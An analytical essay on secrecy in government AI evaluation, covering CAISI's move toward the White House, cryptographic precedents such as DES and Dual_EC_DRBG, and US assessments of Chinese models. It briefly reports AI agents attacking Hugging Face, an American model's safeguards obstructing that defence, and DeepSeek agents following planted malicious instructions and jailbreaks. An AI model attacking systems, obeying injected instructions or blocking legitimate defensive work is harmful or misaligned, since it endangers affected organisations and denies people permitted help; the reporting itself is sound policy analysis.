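### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

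During this dispute, the centre was losing staff and had no permanent director. AP reported that the administration had hired and dismissed one director within days in April. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

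In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that three senior officials would move from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the centre's own department wanted their help before the June order.

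AP reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Their account is broadly consistent with The Information's, though The Information described a change of workplace rather than an informal reporting line.

Critics told AP they feared political interference, and that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry, but they did not describe an actual case. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. A White House official had told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer to AI decision-makers.

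Other people told AP that the change could help the centre, because being closer to the president could make it more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A small testing centre could use both. Officials who work in the White House every day may also find it easier to get a worrying result in front of the president. Accurate tests achieve little if the people who decide what happens to a model ignore them, as decision-makers ignored the experts who were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

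The arrangement would be less troubling if the centre were still publishing its results. Other researchers could then run their own tests on publicly available models and notice if an official score looked too favourable. Without published reports, only people inside the government can tell whether someone has softened a finding, and their superiors may be the ones who softened it. The centre's independence therefore matters more when its results are secret, even if officials had good reasons for the secrecy.

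### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to move AI oversight out of the national-security agencies. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

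Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued for giving the centre a basis in law. Without one, the White House can change the centre's duties and leadership whenever it likes. But a law establishing the centre would not by itself make it publish anything. Congress would also have to require reports, say what officials may redact, and name someone outside the centre to check the redactions. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and it still stopped publishing on instructions from the White House.

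### What one case can show about the spread of secrecy

The American case shows that secrecy around AI testing can extend beyond hazardous material. The June order classified a process for cyber tests. Within five months, officials had also stopped the centre's public reports and withheld the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal discussion behind the programme. An information hazard could explain parts of some of these decisions, but not the withholding of every record in full.

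It is much harder to show that the classified benchmark caused the rest of the secrecy. An administration that disliked publicity might have kept the framework private even if it had never classified a test. The reported instruction to pause the centre's reports came about a week after the order, so both may have been part of the same effort to give the White House and security agencies more control. Trade-secret protections and privilege would have kept some of the records private anyway.

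Earlier American policy suggests that a government can classify its tests without hiding the rules. Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered classified evaluations but publicly described which agency would test for which danger, and by when. The June order is also public. Britain's AI Security Institute keeps many of its tests private, yet in July it published a detailed account of its own failure. The secrecy in Washington therefore looks like a choice that different officials could reverse.

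This case is also not a random sample of government behaviour. Journalists write about documents that officials refuse to release, and organisations sue over them. Documents that officials publish on time attract much less attention, so a list of notable disputes would make excessive secrecy look more common than it is. But if officials hide a programme completely, nobody outside knows to ask about it, so the worst cases might never appear on the list.

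The withheld records may also be more hazardous than their descriptions suggest. The framework could contain a technical annex on the NSA's methods that nobody mentioned to Axios. If a judge read the seven pages and found such material throughout, this would be a much weaker example of secrecy spreading beyond hazardous material. An eventual government release of the framework with only a few lines blacked out would show that officials could have separated the hazardous parts in August.

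## Who accepts the result of a closed evaluation

Even if the secret American framework and the tests behind it are excellent, people outside the process still have to decide whether to believe the results. Many have little to judge by except the reputation of the agency that ran the tests.

A verdict is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it, and in the normative sense if they have good reason to. Many Americans accepted their government's claims about Iraq's weapons although the evidence was poor. People can also reasonably doubt a sound verdict if the experts who reached it keep their reasons secret.

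Cryptography is the closest precedent for closed evaluation of AI, because the NSA has advised the public for decades on which ciphers to trust while keeping much of what it knows secret.

### DES and a secret that strengthened a cipher

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. The agency that later became NIST adopted it in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Outsiders were most suspicious of the S-boxes, eight tables that scramble a message by replacing each group of six bits with four bits, because they did not know why the designers had chosen the numbers in them.

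Early reviews could not settle the matter. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* recounts that a team at Bell Laboratories thought the S-boxes might have hidden trapdoors. Other reviewers found some structures that must have been meant to strengthen the cipher and others that appeared to weaken it, but warned that people easily see patterns in random data. The NSA later revealed several of the design criteria, but the suspicion continued.

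Coppersmith explained the secrecy in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He had worked on the S-boxes at IBM, where the team already knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974. In this attack, someone encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for output differences that occur more often than chance, which can reveal parts of the key. IBM chose S-boxes that made such patterns rare. After talking to the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

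Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, but Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed the same attack independently. They found that it needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages to break DES, far more than an attacker could realistically get the target to encrypt. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they noted that IBM's team had kept its knowledge of the attack secret for 18 years.

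The NSA's advice on the key was much worse for users. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, credited the agency with improving the S-boxes but wrote that it had also advocated shortening the key from 64 bits to 56. He made these points in his contribution to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He knew of no technical justification for the shorter key and thought it might be an early sign of the agency's mixed motives.

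Shortening the DES key from 64 to 56 bits made it 256 times easier to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. At that rate, a 64-bit key would have taken about 20 months. Critics had objected to the short key since the 1970s because they could see its length and estimate the cost of an attack. They were right about the key, but they had no explanation of the S-boxes to check, and they were wrong about those.

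### Dual_EC_DRBG and a suspected back door

Encryption uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the NSA contributed to American standards in the 2000s. The NSA "became the sole editor" of the NIST publication that contained the generator, according to documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden and quoted in the Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*.

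The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. In simplified form, it holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies Q by s and releases the result, sQ, as its random output.
2. It multiplies P by s and turns the result, sP, into its next secret number.

Nobody can feasibly work out s from sQ. But whoever chose the points could have started with a private number d and set P = dQ. In that case

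sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ)

and this person can multiply the output by d to get the generator's next secret number, and from that all its later output. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker must try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

Cryptographers raised the possibility of a back door in the generator while the standard was still a draft. NIST and the other committee members added a method for users to generate their own points but still recommended the originals, and a product had to include those to pass NIST's validation. The Defense Department was already using the generator, and NIST thought a back door was unlikely. Its staff told the 2014 reviewers that they had asked whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. More than 50 validated products included the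 generator.

In September 2013, news reports based on Snowden's documents raised public alarm about the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST immediately advised against using it. NIST (2014) removed the generator from its draft guidance the following April, citing both its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew d, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output, but the suspicion is strong because the documents also described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption.

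| | DES | Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's part | Advised IBM | Contributed the algorithm |
| What outsiders could read | The whole algorithm | The whole algorithm |
| What they could not find out | Why the S-boxes had those values | How the NSA chose P and Q |
| What they suspected | A trapdoor | A trapdoor |
| What they learned later | The S-boxes resisted an attack they had not known about | The NSA had a programme for weakening encryption |

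Outsiders knew somewhat more about Dual_EC_DRBG, because they could describe exactly how a trapdoor would work. But in both cases they could not tell whether the NSA had used its secret knowledge to help them or to spy on them.

Suppose the agency strengthens nine of every ten standards it works on, weakens the tenth, and always keeps its reasons secret. Its secrecy doesn't help an outsider tell which standards it weakened, so for the outsider each one has a 10% chance of having been weakened. A user who can choose an equally good cipher with published reasons has no need to take that risk.

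The NSA is in a similar position in AI testing. It helps set the classified threshold for cyber capabilities, and it also breaks into foreign computer systems, which a capable model might help it do. People who remember Dual_EC_DRBG will want more than an assurance that the NSA has not distorted a test, although its two roles are not evidence that it has.

### Why ISO members refused Simon and Speck

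The NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, in 2013. The following year the American standards body proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight encryption, and NSA employees who had helped design them became the project's editors.

Experts from other countries asked for the reasons behind the design. The NSA supplied a document in 2017, but its security section mostly cited attacks that outsiders had already published. Experts also disputed the document's figures for the safety margin, which is the share of a cipher's repeated scrambling rounds that known attacks cannot reach. The NSA put the margin above 25% for every version, but experts who calculated it from the agency's own statements got a lower figure for about half of them. The editors answered that the experts had misread the document.

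The experts then asked whether the NSA had known of all the published attacks when it released the ciphers, and whether it knew of others. The editors refused to answer in the meeting. In a separate note to the committee, the NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, and its officials told Reuters, "We firmly believe they are secure."

Menn (2017), in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, reported that experts from several countries, including allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, worried that the U.S. National Security Agency was promoting its ciphers because it knew how to break them. The agency agreed to drop all but the strongest versions.

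That was not enough. In three ballots, support among the countries that voted yes or no was 65%, then 68%, then 64%, and the minimum was normally two-thirds. Many countries abstained, often because they lacked the expertise to judge. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project and four to continue, with four abstentions. The working group's members did not have enough information to be confident in the ciphers, but the group stressed that the decision was not a judgement on their security.

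The refusal was partial. In November 2018 ISO published two standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. But the lightweight encryption standard, ISO/IEC (2019), lists three other ciphers instead.

The NSA may have had as good a reason for its silence as IBM had with DES. If so, it lost a standard by keeping the secret. A government that asked an ISO committee to adopt a strict threshold for some AI capability but refused to explain why could expect the same questions.

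### American verdicts on Chinese models

The public mostly learns about official AI tests from headlines. The American centre's best-known public reports are about Chinese models. In September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards (jailbreaking), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI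 dangerous.

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a political attack. He develops AI models without the usual safeguards, so he has a stake in open models. He objected that nobody could reproduce results from private benchmarks, and that the centre had not tested American models for American bias. His complaint that the centre had left out other open models was only partly fair, because it had included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, though not Meta's or Mistral's models.

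His complaint about private benchmarks is stronger against some findings than others. DeepSeek had released its models for download, so anyone could try the jailbreaks or rerun the public benchmarks. Keeping the other benchmarks private limits contamination, but outsiders have to trust the centre's scores on them.

The centre disclosed much of its method when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the hardware, the settings, the agent software and the limits on how much text the model could process. The evaluators also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they were running the model properly.

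The centre combined the results using a method from educational testing, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. On the centre's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds (3^2.3). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The centre concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of about two months.

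The centre published separate scores for SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, and PortBench, one it built and keeps private. Readers can use these scores to test one explanation for the difference, that DeepSeek had trained its model to do well on public benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
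| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model scored 30 points lower on the private test, but the American model GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 points lower. PortBench may be harder for weaker models, so these two columns are poor evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the test. A reader with only the eight-month figure could not have noticed this.

The centre also said that it had chosen its benchmarks in advance rather than picking those on which DeepSeek did badly. Outsiders cannot check that, though they could have if the centre had published a dated hash of the list.

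The Decoder's news article *China is falling behind in the AI race* described Chinese models as losing ground. In its written findings, NIST gave the size of the gap but did not say it was growing.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the institutes did not name. Britain's involvement may reassure readers who distrust Washington, but nobody else can repeat the comparison without knowing which American models were tested.

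The assessment found that a Chinese model was behind. It appeared about six weeks after officials reportedly told the American centre to pause its public reports, so the pause had at least one exception. A government that publishes its rivals' poor results and withholds its own companies' results can mislead the public even if every published number is correct.

### Smaller and open-model developers

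An official review matters to developers because customers may treat it as a seal of approval. Some developers of open models told Nolan that excluding them from the American framework could push customers toward "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit one, or what would happen if they did. Others thought exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, by leaving them with fewer obstacles.

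The framework is voluntary, but Semafor pointed out that deciding whether to opt in would be complicated for a company that officials had not briefed. The company would have to weigh the benefit of a government review against obligations it could not read.

These developers are complaining about the rules rather than any test result. A small company might fully trust the NSA's technical judgement and still object that it cannot find out how to get a model reviewed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

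Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI oversight to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation and savers need to know that banks face strong standards. The comparison also supports some secrecy, because American regulators publish the rules on how much capital a bank must hold but keep the ratings they give individual banks confidential. Small banks can comply with the rules without seeing their competitors' ratings.

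### Allied governments

Allied governments may have to decide whether a model is safe for their own hospitals and power grids. Their companies can also lose access to it because of an American decision, as happened in June when Anthropic suspended two models worldwide. Yet when the White House briefed companies on the framework in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a "trusted partner" with early access. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond.

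Britain is better placed than most because its own institute can test a model and compare the result with the American one. An ally without such an institute can accept the American verdict, pay someone else to test the model or do without. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself. If American officials will not share enough for Europeans to rely on their tests, developers may have to go through similar tests twice.

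Intelligence agencies share secrets with close allies, so a classified test need not be secret from all of them. But an allied minister who has read a classified report may be unable to tell her parliament why she is restricting a popular model. Friendly countries also do not automatically accept an American agency's word, as the German and Japanese experts showed with Simon and Speck.

### States left outside

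Countries outside the alliance have to judge both whether the results are right and what the tests are for. American biodefence work created the same problem in 2001.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development of biological weapons but allows work with dangerous organisms for protective purposes. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret projects to understand biological threats. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment and made harmless bacteria in it, to see whether terrorists could do the same with dangerous ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to re-create a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

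The second of these projects examined much the same question as an uplift study. Officials maintained that all of the work was defensive and legal. Some arms-control experts thought the bomb violated the convention or came close to doing so, and argued that the United States would have objected if another country had built one. Members of the convention had agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes, but the United States had not declared these projects.

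The timing made the damage worse, because about six weeks earlier the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement on declarations and inspections, partly on the grounds that it might expose biodefence and commercial secrets. After the revelations, other governments could suspect that the administration had wanted to protect these projects in particular. The talks collapsed that December. The secret projects made the administration's assurances harder to believe, but they were not the main cause of the collapse, since it had already turned against the agreement.

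A classified AI evaluation that included laboratory work could raise the same suspicion. Biden's 2024 memorandum asked for safeguards against this. A government could reduce the risk by publishing the purpose of the tests and the kinds of work it rules out, without publishing any results.

Some Chinese commentators already regard American security findings as a tool of competition. In September 2026 the technology site Huxiu published a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that recommends publishing a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. In its introduction to the translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu wrote that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China, and that the report did not represent objective fact. This is one editorial note about a think tank, so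 it does not show what the Chinese government or public believes, but its writers could have cited Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek to support their view.

More openness might not persuade readers who assume the evaluation is politically motivated, but it would let Chinese researchers rerun the tests and point to specific mistakes, which other countries could then check.

### Whose trust a regulator needs

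Supporters of closed evaluation can reply that a regulator needs the trust only of the people who must act on its findings. The yearly assessments of American nuclear warheads serve their purpose although the public cannot check them. Similarly, if officials find that a model helps people build weapons, the developer who has to fix it can see the evidence. Anthropic worked with the nuclear agency on this basis. The leading AI companies also agreed to the White House framework, although the public could not read it.

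This reply is a good one for tests that lead to a private repair. It is weaker when many people have to act, and how much they need to trust the finding depends on what acting would cost them. If p is the probability that a warning is true, L is the loss that acting on it would prevent, and C is the cost of acting, then acting is worthwhile when

p × L > C

Suppose a bank can replace its encryption early for an extra $2 million, and a successful attack would cost it $100 million. It should act if it thinks the warning has more than a 2% chance of being right. A company that would have to spend $10 million replacing a cheap AI model to avoid a possible $20 million loss should act only if it thinks the warning's chance of being right is above 50%.

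The December 2026 warning about cryptography resembles the bank's case. Most organisations would have had to move to post-quantum encryption eventually, so they lose little by moving early, even if they doubt the NSA. The recommended replacements also came from a public competition that NIST began in 2016, so nobody has to take the NSA's word for them.

Warnings about Chinese models are closer to the other case. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already use these models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Some users may believe the official warnings and still think the low price justifies the risk. Security can also be a reason to choose a Chinese model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to one because the safeguards on an American model got in the way of its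 defence, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

The committee warned that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If that is right, companies cannot rely on their own tests to decide whether to replace a model, and they need to know what the government has found. The committee put part of its report in a classified annex. Members of Congress may find the annex convincing, but most of the companies that would have to pay to replace their models cannot read it.
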